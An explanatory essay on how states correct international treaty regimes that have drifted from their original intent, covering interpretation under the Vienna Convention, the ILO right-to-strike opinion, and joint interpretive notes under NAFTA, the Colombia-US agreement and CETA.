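# How States Correct International Treaty Regimes That Have Drifted from Their Original Intent

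## What does it mean for a treaty regime to drift, and why is drift hard to reverse?

A treaty is a written agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, that binds them under international law. Those that accept it are its parties. Usually, a government's representatives sign the text and the state later ratifies it, which means that it formally commits itself. In many countries, parliament must vote before the state can ratify. Once the treaty is in force, a party must carry it out in good faith and cannot use its own domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so.

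Those two duties appear in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which sets the general rules for making, interpreting, changing and ending treaties. States adopted it on 23 May 1969, and it entered into force on 27 January 1980. Courts apply its rules on interpretation even to older treaties because they regard those rules as customary law, which is unwritten law based on what states consistently do and accept as binding.

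Many treaties create bodies to apply them, such as a yearly conference of the parties, a committee of experts, a secretariat or a court. A treaty regime consists of the treaty itself and the decisions these bodies issue and the habits governments develop over the years. A regime drifts when a gap grows between how it works and what its parties intended when they agreed to it.

Treaties are more exposed to drift than other kinds of international law. Binder (2024), in *Change and the Law of Treaties*, points out that a treaty tends to "freeze" the law when it is adopted, while customary law follows what states do. Some change after adoption is healthy. Gordon and Pohl (2015), in *Investment Treaties over Time*, a study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, describe a permanent tension between stability, which makes the law predictable, and flexibility, which keeps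 it in line with new circumstances. Change becomes a problem when the parties did not choose it and cannot reverse it.

### Three complaints that share a name

Governments that complain of drift may mean quite different things, and the remedies differ too.

When people say a treaty regime has drifted, they most often mean that judges or officials have extended the text. Many examples come from investment treaties, most modern versions of which let a foreign investor sue a state before a tribunal set up under the treaty. This is known as investor-state arbitration. Poulsen's *Bounded Rationality and Economic Diplomacy* (2015) recounts how these treaties emerged in response to the wave of expropriations in the post-colonial era. Outright expropriation became less common in the late 1970s, but the treaties' vague terms remained, and investors have since used them to challenge unstable or opaque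 government decisions of many kinds, including environmental rules. Tribunals have also extended the terms inconsistently. In 2003 a tribunal hearing a claim by SGS, an inspection company, against Pakistan read one clause narrowly, worried that it was "susceptible of almost indefinite expansion", and Pakistan won. Five months later, though no government had changed the wording, a different tribunal read a largely similar clause in the company's favour, against the Philippines.

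In other cases the world changes but the text does not. The United Nations Charter still lists the Soviet Union as a permanent member of the Security Council. Russia took the seat when the Soviet Union dissolved, and nobody amended the article. That case was easy because other states accepted the change. A harder case is the gradual shift in investment flows. Gordon and Pohl note that the distinction between capital-exporting and capital-importing countries has become less clear, so a country that signed investment treaties to protect its own companies abroad may now receive large foreign investments and face claims at home. A treaty can keep its original meaning and still have effects that its drafters never considered.

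Sometimes the parties simply change their minds. Australia announced that it would stop seeking investor-state arbitration in its treaties, but after a change of government it began deciding case by case in late 2013. Its agreement with South Korea, signed in April 2014, includes the procedure, while its agreement with Japan, signed that July, does not. A change of mind is not strictly drift, since the regime may be working as its parties intended. But a government that regrets a bargain has an incentive to claim that a tribunal distorted it, because that is a more respectable complaint. The difference matters because a better court can correct a misreading, but a government that regrets the bargain needs a new one, and the other parties may want something in return.

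### Why "original intent" is itself in dispute

Drift as defined above needs a starting point, and lawyers disagree about where to find it.

Article 31 of the Vienna Convention contains what lawyers call the general rule of interpretation. An interpreter acting in good faith starts from the ordinary meaning of the treaty's terms, and reads them in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble, the annexes and any related agreement that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. The interpreter must also take into account three things from outside the text:

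- later agreements between the parties about its meaning;
- later practice that shows the parties agree on its meaning;
- other rules of international law that apply between them.

Under Article 32, interpreters turn to preparatory records, such as drafts, minutes and statements from the negotiations, after applying the general rule. They may use these records to confirm the meaning they have reached, or to determine the meaning if the general rule leaves the text ambiguous or leads to an absurd result.

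For much of the history of international law, according to Zarbiyev's *A Quiet Revolution in the Making?* (2023), scholars presented interpretation as a search for the common intention of the parties. On that view, the parties have a natural authority over their treaty, and an outsider who corrects them faces what some scholars call the "paradox of knowing better". The drafters of the Vienna Convention chose to focus on the text instead, on the theory that it expresses the parties' intention. Zarbiyev argues that, as a result, governments may be the best witnesses to what they meant but have no special claim to know what the words mean. Anyone with a good argument can therefore compete with them over what a treaty means, and judges, expert committees and campaign groups now do.

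One objection to relying on negotiating records is that it can be unfair to those who did not take part in the negotiations, even though the records look like the most direct evidence of what negotiators wanted. Shirlow and Waibel (2021), in *A Sliding Scale Approach to Travaux*, observe that private claimants are usually absent from treaty negotiations, so heavy use of the records can put an investor at a disadvantage against a state that took part. States that join late face a similar problem, because a country that ratifies a treaty decades after its adoption has agreed to a text and may never have seen the minutes.

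Evolutive interpretation, by contrast, lets the meaning of a term change over time, so that a court applies the word as people understand it now. Its defenders present it as a theory of what the parties originally wanted, even though it seems to permit drift. They argue that negotiators who put a generic word in a treaty with no end date probably expected its meaning to change. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the principal court of the United Nations, reasoned this way in 2009 in a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over a river. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica navigation rights for purposes of "commerce", and the Court held that the word now covers carrying tourists. Binder lists "territorial status" and "sacred trust" among other terms that courts have treated this way, and reports that some scholars regard whole classes of treaty, above all human rights treaties, as open-ended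 in the same sense.

In principle, there is a limit to how far interpretation can change a treaty. The ICJ held in 1950 that its duty was "to interpret the Treaties, not to revise them". But the parties to a drift dispute cannot agree on where interpretation stops and revision starts.

A recent case shows how much depends on the method. Convention No. 87 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, dates from 1948 and has 158 ratifications. It guarantees workers and employers the freedom to form organisations and organise their activities. The word "strike" does not appear in it, and Mondaq's *International Court Of Justice Recognizes The Right To Strike* (2026) describes the omission as deliberate. Employers' groups argued that the drafting history showed no intention to include strikes. Workers' representatives replied that a right to strike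 is inherent in freedom of association and that the ILO's supervisory bodies had long recognised it. The dispute split the organisation in 2012, and in 2023 its governing body referred the question to the International Court of Justice. The court's non-binding advisory opinion, *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), concluded by ten votes to four that the convention protects the right.

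Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, follows the Court through Article 31:

1. The judges treated the silence of the text as inconclusive.
2. They found that strikes fit the ordinary meaning of "activities" when an organisation exists to further and defend workers' interests, and that the purpose of the convention supported this reading.
3. They looked for a later agreement among the parties and found none.
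4. They looked for a common practice and found states divided.
5. They turned to other rules of international law.

Pradhan accepts the result but would have preferred reasoning based more firmly on state consent. The Orlando Advocate's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* reports blunter criticism from two of the dissenting judges: Judge Peter Tomka argued that the majority had stretched the convention beyond what states had agreed, and Judge Xue Hanqin called the opinion "human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation".

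Whether this regime has drifted depends on the starting point. An employer who starts from the 1948 records sees decades of drift that the Court has now endorsed, while a union that starts from the convention's purpose sees none. The records are also a weaker guide here than they first appear, since the United Nations had fewer than 60 members in 1948 and most of the 158 ratifying states cannot have helped to draft the text. No neutral measurement will settle the matter, and a frank government will often have to admit that by "original intent" it means the reading it prefers.

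### Why states leave gaps and let judges fill them

States could avoid some of these disputes by writing more precise treaties, but they often don't, partly because nobody can foresee every case and partly because some states would refuse to sign a more precise text. Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract. Pauwelyn and Elsig (2013), in *The Politics of Treaty Interpretation*, use this idea to explain why some tribunals read treaties more boldly than others. A tribunal has more of what they call "interpretation space" when the treaty is less complete and when its member states find it harder to act together.

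States have increasingly given judges the job of filling gaps in treaties. In *Agents or Trustees?*, Alter (2008) counted 26 permanent international courts, up from seven in 1985. Political scientists have two rival accounts of what governments get from this delegation.

On one account, judges are agents and states are their principal, the party that delegates a task and can take it back. States can decline to reappoint a judge, cut a court's budget or rewrite its mandate, and judges, knowing this, moderate their rulings in advance. Alter quotes the legal scholar Paul Stephan, who reasoned that judges who can be replaced have an incentive not to upset the countries that nominate them, and that a state unhappy with its judge's direction can soon pick a "sounder" one. If this account is right, drift should be modest and should correct itself within a few rounds of appointments.

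Alter herself sees international judges as closer to trustees. By her definition, governments choose a trustee for a personal or professional reputation and give the trustee authority to decide by professional judgement, and the trustee acts for a beneficiary other than those governments. Governments appoint trustees to make their promises credible, and a judge who takes their instructions would not help. Threats against a trustee work badly. The principal is nearly always a group of states, so an unhappy government must first persuade the others that the old position was better than the one the ruling created. Judges with strong professional norms may also accept punishment rather than look obedient. Governments can abolish the court, but they would then lose its benefits along with its rulings. Alter therefore expects governments to argue, settle cases out of court or send new tasks elsewhere,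 and to defy the ruling or leave only as a last resort.

Stone Sweet and Brunell (2013), in *Trustee Courts and the Judicialization of International Regimes*, define a trustee court as the authoritative interpreter of its regime, with compulsory jurisdiction and important rulings that states find "virtually impossible" to reverse in practice. They apply the label to the courts of the European Convention on Human Rights, the European Union and the World Trade Organization (WTO), though the United States later disabled the WTO's Appellate Body by blocking appointments to it. Their most useful finding for the study of drift is a pattern they call majoritarian activism. Judges tend to adopt rules that most member states already follow, or that have wide support, but that the states would never have adopted themselves because adoption required unanimity. It follows that a minority that could have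 vetoed such a rule as an amendment can remove it after the ruling only if every state agrees, including the majority that favors it.

The two accounts are hard to test against each other because a court that never provokes governments may fear them or may just agree with them. Alter complains that supporters of the agent theory can explain any outcome: some have cited the short terms of judges on the European Union's court as evidence of control, while others have cited the unanimity needed to change European rules as evidence of autonomy. Pauwelyn and Elsig take a position in between. They argue that judges need both space for expansive readings and a motive to use it, and that motives vary with a tribunal's lifespan, constituency, rivals and the legal tradition of its members. They offer examples but leave the empirical testing to others.

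The agent and trustee theories both imply that correcting drift depends on how many states have to act together, so their disagreement matters less here than it seems to. The agent theory predicts that a court will be autonomous wherever the threshold for rewriting its mandate is high. Under the trustee theory, threats will fail wherever the principal is made up of many states.

### Governments that did not know what they were signing

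The argument so far assumes that the parties to a treaty had a clear original intent. Poulsen's work on investment treaties casts doubt on that by examining why so many governments accepted the risk of large claims. States have signed more than 3,000 of these treaties, mostly in the 1990s and early 2000s, and investors had filed more than 600 known claims by 2015. Some were very large for the countries involved. A 2003 dispute cost the Czech government over $350 million, as much as its entire health budget.

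Lauge Poulsen argues that many developing countries did not see the risk of being sued under their investment treaties. In *An interview with Lauge Poulsen, author of Bounded Rationality and Economic Diplomacy* (2016), published by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a think tank, he said that officials in many of these countries regarded the treaties as "little more than diplomatic tokens of goodwill". Hardly any investors had sued in the 1980s and 1990s, so officials assumed that hardly any would. They also expected the treaties to attract foreign investment, but the surveys Poulsen reviews suggest that few investors paid attention to them. He explains the pattern by bounded rationality, the finding from psychology and economics that people decide with limited information and attention, stick with defaults, and give too little weight to risks they have not experienced.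 *When the claim hits* (Poulsen and Aisbett, 2013) found that developing countries often ignored the treaties' risks until they were sued themselves, even after seeing a neighbour lose a case.

The evidence is fairly broad. Poulsen's doctoral thesis, *Sacrificing sovereignty by chance* (2011), combined statistics and archives with more than a hundred interviews. The archives matter because an official whose country has lost a large case has good reason to remember having been naive, and records written before the claims are less suspect. Poulsen does say that some developing countries were very well equipped to negotiate. Gordon and Pohl also mention a more charitable reading, that governments signed for several domestic and foreign policy reasons and saw no need for detailed legal analysis.

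Either reading changes the usual picture of drift. If a government thought the treaty it was signing was only symbolic, the gap between its expectations and the regime existed from the day of signature and became visible only when a claim arrived. Poulsen thinks Western officials also underestimated the protections before arbitrators "filled in the blanks". Some parties to such a treaty therefore hardly had an original intent to restore. Those governments want to make a real decision about the treaty's content for the first time, and they need the agreement of partners who may be satisfied with the existing text.

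### The arithmetic of unanimity

Even if the parties agree on what they originally meant, they may be unable to restore that meaning. A simple calculation helps show why, though it is not an estimate for any real treaty.

Suppose a treaty regime can change course only if all *n* parties agree, and each party independently has a 10% chance of preferring the drifted reading. The chance that every party wants correction is then 0.9 to the power *n*. The table shows the result for treaties of four sizes, using both a 10% and a 1% chance that each party prefers the drifted reading.

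| Parties | A treaty of that size | All want correction, 10% chance of dissent each | All want correction, 1% chance of dissent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A bilateral investment treaty | 81% | 98% |
| 3 | North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) | 73% | 97% |
| 46 | European Convention on Human Rights | 0.8% | 63% |
| 166 | WTO agreements (after the 2024 accessions) | about 1 in 40 million | 19% |

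In the 10% column, every government is very likely to favour correction, yet with 46 parties correction almost never happens, mainly because of the decision rule. If three quarters of those parties could decide, the chance of reaching that threshold would be above 99%.

The assumption of independence is false, and dropping it can raise or lower the chance of unanimity. States move in blocs and react to the same events, and if all the parties always thought alike, the chance of unanimity would be 90% whatever their number. But their interests can also conflict. A reading that costs one party money often earns money for another, and then even two states may be unable to agree on a correction. In 1997, for example, the ICJ found that Hungary and Slovakia had both breached a 1977 treaty on dams on the Danube and told them to negotiate a solution. They had still not found one when Binder wrote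 more than 25 years later.

The calculation also treats preferences as fixed, but governments can bargain for agreement. A state that likes the drifted reading may give it up in return for money, market access or a concession in another negotiation. Such side payments make correction more likely than the table indicates, although the total needed rises with the number of states that can hold out for one. Parties that disagree can often concede less by signing a vague text that each reads in its own way. A formal correction may then go through even though they never agreed on its content, which leaves the next tribunal with a new gap to fill. States that want a correction may also disagree about what it should be. The formula omits this difficulty, which makes the real odds worse.

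When the parties to a treaty fail to agree, the default outcome in most regimes is that the interpretation already in use continues, so a party that benefits from drift can keep it by doing nothing.

States have developed several tools to get around this. Gordon and Pohl found that in investment law governments rarely used the ones they had. The main ones are:

- **Joint interpretation.** All the parties state what a provision means, as the NAFTA governments did in 2001 for part of their investment chapter.
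- **Appeals body.** A standing body reviews the legal rulings of first-instance panels or tribunals and can reverse them.
- **Exit.** One party leaves, or all of them end the treaty, although a survival clause may keep its protections in force for years afterwards.
- **Renegotiation.** The parties replace the treaty or adopt an amendment, a formal change to its text that usually needs ratification.
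- **Adjustment.** The parties change technical terms with binding effect and without a new ratification; members of the whaling convention adopted their moratorium on commercial whaling through a procedure of this type.
- **Expiry clause.** The treaty ends on a set date unless the parties renew it, so that doing nothing no longer preserves the drifted reading.

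## Can the parties tell a tribunal what their treaty means?

A joint interpretation seems to be the easiest way to correct drift, because governments can agree on one through an exchange of diplomatic notes, usually without a parliamentary vote. It is harder to say whether a tribunal must follow that interpretation.

### What the general rules allow

In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the ICJ, held that the right to interpret a rule authoritatively belongs "solely to the person or body who has power to modify or suppress it". On this view, states that can amend a treaty can also interpret it authoritatively.

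The Vienna Convention contains a weaker version of the idea. Article 31(3) only requires an interpreter to take into account the parties' later agreements (paragraph (a)) and later practice that shows they agree (paragraph (b)). *Possible reform of investor-State dispute settlement (ISDS)* (2020), a note by the secretariat of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), treats agreements and practice as equal in force but practice as harder to prove.

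A tribunal can take the parties' statement into account without following it. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed conclusions on these two paragraphs in 2018. Under them, an agreement can count even if it is not legally binding, and interpreters should presume that the parties meant to interpret their treaty, not amend it. But Marotti (2022) points out in *Masters of Their (Investment) Treaties* that, according to the Commission's commentary, a later agreement is not necessarily conclusive. A tribunal that has only Article 31 to apply weighs the governments' statement alongside the text, context and purpose, and it may decide that the text supports a different reading.

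There is also disagreement over whether the parties' original or present intent counts. UNCITRAL understands the Commission to accept agreements based on what the parties want now. But tribunals in two 2007 awards against Argentina suggested that a later agreement matters only if it addresses the original intent. If the Commission is right, governments can use joint interpretation to adopt a new intent as well as to correct drift.

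### Clauses that bind the tribunal

Some treaties remove the doubt by making the parties' interpretation binding. NAFTA, which took effect between Canada, Mexico and the United States in 1994, was the first investment agreement with such a clause. Its Article 1131(2) made any interpretation by the Free Trade Commission, a committee of the three trade ministers, binding on investment tribunals.

A compilation by UNCITRAL shows that later drafters tightened the wording. Under the 2018 agreement that replaced NAFTA, an award "must be consistent with" the commission's decision. Australia and China extended their clause to any "ongoing or subsequent dispute". The 2012 treaty between Canada and China instead requires the tribunal, for certain defences, to ask the two governments for a joint interpretation. If they produce none within 60 days, the tribunal decides alone. This default is sensible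 because it prevents a government from freezing a case by refusing to agree.

Few investment treaties expressly allow the parties to issue binding interpretations. Using a United Nations database, the UNCITRAL secretariat counted 126 out of 2,573 (4.9%) that do, and only 31 that set up a committee to issue them. Older treaties mostly lack these clauses, but governments need them there because investors bring most new claims under treaties that are at least 15 to 20 years old. Outside investment law, WTO members have a comparable power. The parties to the European Convention on Human Rights do not, so a political text such as their Chișinău Declaration can at most persuade the court.

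### The NAFTA note of 2001

NAFTA is the best test of a binding clause because its parties used the clause during a dispute about fair and equitable treatment, a promise found in most investment treaties and the basis of many successful claims. Article 1105(1) of NAFTA required each state to give investments from the other two "treatment in accordance with international law, including fair and equitable treatment".

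Much depends on the word "including". If fairness is a separate promise, an investor only has to show that the government acted unfairly. If fairness is just part of international law, the investor has to show conduct bad enough to breach international law generally, and the old cases set a high bar. Canada relied on rulings from the 1920s, particularly *Neer*, and summed up their standard as "egregious" misconduct.

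The first tribunals applied different tests. In August 2000 the tribunal in *Metalclad* found that Mexico had treated an investor unfairly, without asking whether its conduct was especially grave. In November the tribunal in *S.D. Myers* reasoned that a breach requires treatment so unjust or arbitrary that it is unacceptable "from the international perspective".

The most generous reading came on 10 April 2001. Pope & Talbot, an American timber company with three sawmills in British Columbia, had challenged the way Canada ran export quotas for softwood lumber. In *Pope & Talbot Inc* (2001), the tribunal held that fairness came on top of whatever international law required, with no need for shocking behaviour. It admitted that the wording of the article suggested otherwise, but it gave several reasons for departing from it:

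- The American model investment treaty of 1987, which Canada and several European states had followed, clearly made fairness an additional duty.
- The NAFTA states were unlikely to have promised each other's investors less than they had promised investors from elsewhere.
- If they had, an investor could get around the limit through NAFTA's most-favoured-nation clause, which entitles it to treatment as good as any other country's investors receive.

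The tribunal rejected the complaints about how Canada had shared out the quotas. It found one breach, in a "verification review" in which officials became hostile to the company after it brought its claim.

Less than four months later, on 31 July, the three ministers signed the NAFTA Free Trade Commission's *Notes of Interpretation of Certain Chapter 11 Provisions* (2001). They declared that Article 1105(1) prescribes "the customary international law minimum standard of treatment of aliens" and that fair and equitable treatment requires nothing more. They added that a breach of another NAFTA provision, or of another treaty, does not establish a breach of Article 1105. This last point was a response to the majority in *Myers*, who had found Canada in breach of Article 1105 because it had broken the rule against discrimination.

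The Pope & Talbot tribunal had not finished. It still had to fix damages, and Canada sent it the ministers' note without comment. The arbitrators responded with a list of questions. Who had first raised the matter with the Commission? Did the ministers know that Canada would use the note in this case? Their answer to the note itself, in the NAFTA Arbitral Tribunal's *Pope & Talbot Inc. v. Government of Canada* (2002), went in four steps:

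1. A tribunal must check for itself whether a document that ministers call an interpretation really is one.
2. If forced to choose, this tribunal would call the note an amendment.
3. It did not have to choose. It treated the note as a binding interpretation, and as binding even on its own earlier finding against Canada.
4. Canada had breached Article 1105 anyway, because its officials' threats and misrepresentations were egregious even by Canada's own standard.

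The tribunal applied the note under protest and reached the same result, although some later accounts wrongly describe it as refusing to apply the note. The company, which had claimed $500 million, received about $527,000, according to Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA* page on the case.

Other tribunals accepted the note more readily. When ADF, a Canadian steel company, sued the United States over a rule that favoured American steel, Canada intervened to support the United States' criticism of the Pope & Talbot award. In January 2003 the ADF tribunal held that nothing in NAFTA let it ask whether the note was really an amendment. It reasoned that no "more authentic and authoritative source of instruction" on the parties' intentions was possible, because the note came from all of them. The tribunal in *Methanex*, a Canadian company's challenge to California's ban on a petrol additive, also accepted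 the note in 2005. It added that even a far-reaching change would have been valid, since the Vienna Convention lets parties amend a treaty by agreement.

So the ministers won the argument about authority, but they did less well on substance because they had tied fairness to custom, and custom changes. The Pope & Talbot arbitrators had already rejected the idea that custom was "frozen in amber" in the 1920s, because states had since signed more than 1,800 bilateral investment treaties, most of them promising fair treatment, and custom comes from what states do. In *Merrill & Ring*, a case against Canada that began in 2006, the tribunal accepted that the note was binding but found that custom had grown to protect investors more broadly. After the note, the dispute was about what custom required rather than what "fair" meant, and tribunals kept much of their discretion in deciding that.

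### Interpretation or amendment?

Amendments and interpretations differ in who must approve them and when they apply. Under NAFTA's Article 2202, an amendment needed approval through each country's own legal procedures, while an interpretation needed only the ministers' agreement. An amendment creates a new rule that applies from then on, whereas an interpretation states what the rule always meant and so applies from the treaty's first day.

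Pope & Talbot's lawyers argued that the ministers had added the word "customary" to Article 1105. The article refers to "international law", which under the statute of the ICJ has several sources, including treaties and general principles as well as custom. The lawyers said the added word limited the obligation to custom. Sir Robert Jennings, a former president of the ICJ, supported this view in an opinion for the claimant in *Methanex*. Canada replied that the arbitrators had themselves interpreted Article 1105, so the ministers were also interpreting it when they gave it a different meaning.

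In November 2000, Canada's lawyer told the tribunal that he could find no records of the treaty's drafting. Under pressure, Canada handed over about 1,500 pages in April 2002, including more than 40 drafts. None of the drafts used the word "customary" to qualify "international law", and the tribunal took this as a sign that the ministers had changed the text.

The drafts can be read either way. The first 18 used the American model formula, which plainly makes fairness an additional duty. The nineteenth replaced it with the wording that made fairness part of international law, as one would expect if the negotiators had decided to drop the additional duty, which is what the United States maintained. The tribunal discounted the change because it came in a "lawyers' revision", where policy does not usually change, and no document explained it. But the three governments' claim that they were only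 reaffirming their original meaning was less believable because one of them had denied having the records.

If tribunals may review whether a note interprets the treaty or amends it, the arbitrators whose reading the governments want to correct get to judge the correction, and the clause that makes such notes binding has effect only when they agree. If tribunals may not review this, as the ADF tribunal held, ministers can amend a treaty without their parliaments by calling the amendment an interpretation. The *Methanex* answer, that parties may amend however they like, is hard to reconcile with a treaty that has its own amendment procedure. Marotti agrees with ADF on the law but expects tribunals to disregard a note in extreme cases, where it openly rewrites the treaty or is aimed at the outcome of a particular dispute.

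Everyone seems to accept that a joint interpretation may not contradict the ordinary meaning of the text, and governments meeting at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in March 2026 agreed to this limit. Vaguer terms leave more room for interpretation, so a joint interpretation can help governments that want to narrow "fair and equitable" but not those that want to remove a precise promise.

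### Changing the law during the case

The longest-lasting complaint about the 2001 note concerns its timing. Canada was the defendant in the case and, with two other states, had written the rule the tribunal had to apply. The arbitrators reminded Canada of the principle that nobody should be judge in their own cause. Christoph Schreuer, a leading writer on investment arbitration, considers such an arrangement incompatible with fair procedure.

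Desierto's *Joint Decisions by State Parties* (2012) is less critical of the NAFTA note, which came from a standing body and did not address any particular dispute. She worries more about newer clauses that let states interpret a provision for one pending case, because the arbitrators would have to accept whatever interpretation the states sent them and the investor could not appeal.

The legal scholar Anthea Roberts made the best-known case for considering the parties' views in *Power and Persuasion in Investment Treaty Interpretation* (2010). She argues that states want to win as defendants but also have a legitimate and lasting interest in the treaty's meaning as parties to it, so tribunals that treat them only as defendants ignore good evidence of what the treaty means. Reciprocity offers some protection against abuse, because a government that narrows the treaty's protections for foreign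 investors also narrows them for its own companies abroad. This check is strong between Canada and the United States, whose companies invest heavily in each other's economies, but much weaker for a state with few investors abroad.

Investors answer that they relied on the treaty's terms when they invested, and that the states should not change those terms afterwards. Some lawyers compare an investor to a third state. Under Article 37(2) of the Vienna Convention, the parties to a treaty sometimes cannot revoke a third state's rights without its consent. Marotti finds the comparison misplaced and reports that, apart from isolated rulings, courts and states have not adopted it.

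The argument that investors relied on the generous reading when they decided to invest is weak in the NAFTA case. Pope & Talbot filed its claim in 1999, before any NAFTA tribunal had published that reading, and every investor could see from the start, in Article 1131(2), that the ministers could issue binding interpretations. Reliance is a much stronger argument when it concerns litigation, because a company that has paid for a lawsuit and won on liability can fairly object when its opponent helps to change the test before the damages stage.

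Governments could meet most of the objection by issuing interpretations earlier or by exempting pending cases, and some have. The Dutch model treaty of 2018 excludes interpretations issued after a tribunal has been formed. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted the clause on binding interpretations in the EU's trade agreement with Canada, on the understanding that interpretations would not affect disputes already decided or under way. The drawback is that a government facing a large claim under a reading it never expected cannot rely on the correction in that case, and must win on other grounds or lose.

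### Why governments rarely use it

NAFTA's parties issued only one substantive interpretive note while the agreement was in force. Canada's archived list, *NAFTA Free Trade Commission*, includes later statements on investment cases, but they concern procedure, such as how to give notice of a claim. The United States did not adopt another binding joint interpretation until 15 January 2025, when it and Colombia issued one under their 2012 trade agreement.

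*The Colombia-US 2025 joint interpretation* (Côté, Hamamoto and colleagues, 2025) shows how much further that text went. The two governments repeated the link between fair and equitable treatment and custom, but they also tried to define custom. They excluded good faith from fair and equitable treatment, limited its ban on discrimination to takings of property and access to justice, and stated that rulings by international courts and tribunals are not in themselves state practice. These additions appear to address the gap that *Merrill & Ring* exposed. They may not hold, because two states can settle what their own treaty means but cannot decide the content of custom, which all states share.

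The Colombian text applies from the treaty's entry into force, and the United States soon relied on it in a submission in the then-pending case *Sea Search-Armada v. Colombia*. All five known claims under the agreement had been against Colombia, so the United States was narrowing the rights of its own investors. This fits Roberts's view that a state can act as a guardian of the treaty as well as a defendant. Côté and colleagues still expect that tribunals may resist, and they cite the *Infinito Gold* tribunal's warning that an agreement made after a case has begun could threaten due process.

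States have issued few such notes in a quarter of a century. *Reforming the investment treaty regime*, a Brookings paper first published by Chatham House, attributes this more to practical obstacles than to disagreement. Some officials do not know that they have the power, and others wrongly fear that they would need ratification. Serial talks with dozens of partners are expensive, and ministers get no signing ceremony for a clarification. This diagnosis is informed testimony from a decade of first-hand dealings with negotiators, not a measurement. It probably understates the difficulty that, once a claim exists, the investor's home government has to be willing to hurt its own company's chances.

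When the parties do not say what their treaty means, tribunals rely on earlier arbitral decisions. In a study of 98 awards that UNCITRAL cites, such decisions made up 38% of the sources that tribunals used for interpretation. Material from the treaty parties, including the treaties themselves and the negotiating records, made up 29%.

### India's campaign and the agreement between Canada and the EU

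India made the most ambitious attempt to apply joint interpretation to old treaties. In 2016, while ending many of its investment treaties, it asked 25 partners whose treaties it could not yet leave to sign a joint statement narrowing the main protections. Bangladesh signed in 2017 and Colombia in 2018. Brookings says the campaign has "largely failed so far". This is probably because India offered little in return. A country whose companies had invested heavily in India would give up protection by signing, but could keep the old terms for the time being by not replying.

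Colombia has since gone further. South Centre's *The Constitutional Shield* (2025) reports that the country's Constitutional Court, alarmed by the number of claims against Colombia, now makes ratification of some investment treaties conditional on negotiating binding joint declarations. Colombian negotiators can therefore credibly tell a partner that there will be no treaty without the declaration. This threat works only before ratification, so it doesn't help with treaties already in force.

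The Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) between Canada and the EU provides the main recent example of an interpretive note issued before anyone has sued. Its Article 8.31(3) makes interpretations by a joint committee binding on tribunals and lets the committee choose the date from which they bind. IISD's *EU and Canada issue joint interpretative statements on CETA investment standards* (2024) described the interpretation as an outcome of a meeting on 9 February 2024, but the text that Global Affairs Canada (2024) published was a draft awaiting adoption. The committee adopted an interpretation on 5 March 2026 (Global Affairs Canada, 2026). It covers fair and equitable treatment, indirect expropriation (measures that destroy an investment's value without taking the property) and climate policy.

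Opinions differ on how much the CETA Joint Committee's binding interpretation does. IISD's *CETA Joint Committee Adopts Binding Interpretation to Protect Climate and Environmental Measures* (2026) presents it as a legal shield, under which non-discriminatory measures to protect the environment or combat climate change do not breach the two main investment protections. Torys' *CETA investment regime picks up steam* (2026) calls the interpretations relatively narrow and, more importantly, notes that the text binds tribunals only once CETA's investment chapter enters into force. The chapter was not yet in force when the committee acted, because several EU member states had not ratified the agreement.

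This is close to ideal for fairness, because no investor has a claim pending and anyone who invests later can read the note first. It shows little about correcting drift, since no tribunal has yet interpreted the chapter and there is no drift to correct. Heath also argues in *Evaluating the Proposed Joint Interpretation* that no such text can remove foreign investors' separate procedure, their chance of large awards or the leverage that comes with both. These features follow from the treaty's design, and only amendment or revocation can change them.

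### When one state speaks alone

A government that cannot get its treaty partners to agree on an interpretation can still state its own. Switzerland did so in October 2003, after the tribunal in the SGS case against Pakistan read a clause of the Swiss treaty narrowly. The Swiss authorities wrote that they were "alarmed" and complained that the tribunal had asked Pakistan what the clause meant but had never asked them. The letter could not change the award, but it shows that drift can also hurt investors and that a home state may want a tribunal to read its treaty more broadly.

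A more orderly route is for a treaty party that is not the defendant to make a submission during the case. NAFTA's Article 1128 gave all three states this right, and they used it in at least 33 cases. Since 2022, Rule 68 of ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, has required tribunals to accept such submissions on questions of interpretation. One state's view is not binding, but if the defendant and every other party argue for the same reading, their pleadings together may amount to the agreement that Article 31(3) requires. UNCITRAL's secretariat describes these submissions as "extremely rich yet currently underexploited".

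Before the 2001 note, the NAFTA states had little success with submissions on what the treaty meant. In Pope & Talbot, the United States told the tribunal what the drafters of Article 1105 had intended. The arbitrators gave this account little deference because the United States pointed only to the text and neither Canada nor Mexico had endorsed it. A submission probably carries most weight if the state took the same position before it had a stake in a case. UNCITRAL lists consistency over time, quality of reasoning and timing among the things that make a non-binding interpretation persuasive.

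### One statement for many treaties

The Brookings paper proposes a plurilateral mechanism, open to any group of willing states, to avoid the burden of bilateral talks. An international organisation would look for common ground, draft interpretative statements on disputed clauses, and let each government choose which to accept. A statement would govern every treaty between governments that had accepted it.

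If 20 governments each have a treaty with all the others, clarifying one clause in all 190 treaties would take 190 separate negotiations, but a common text would need only 20 signatures. A government that doesn't sign blocks the clarification only in its own treaties, because each treaty needs the agreement of just its two parties.

Governments have started to build something like this. In the OECD's *Modernising Investment Treaties* (2026), the secretariat summarises a March 2026 meeting to which it had invited 101 jurisdictions; by June, the OECD counted 143 in the programme. Delegates worked on a draft about indirect expropriation, under which a non-discriminatory measure that a government adopts in good faith to protect public welfare would not count as expropriation, except in rare circumstances. They disagreed over whether to mention proportionality, because some feared that arbitrators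 would use the word to second-guess governments' choices.

Many delegates preferred a separate instrument for each clause, in which each government would list the treaties it wanted to cover. They said tribunals had ignored general declarations. The secretariat suggested that governments could exclude pending cases. The delegates also asked whether anyone had ever issued an interpretation several decades after the treaty and, if so, how tribunals had treated it.

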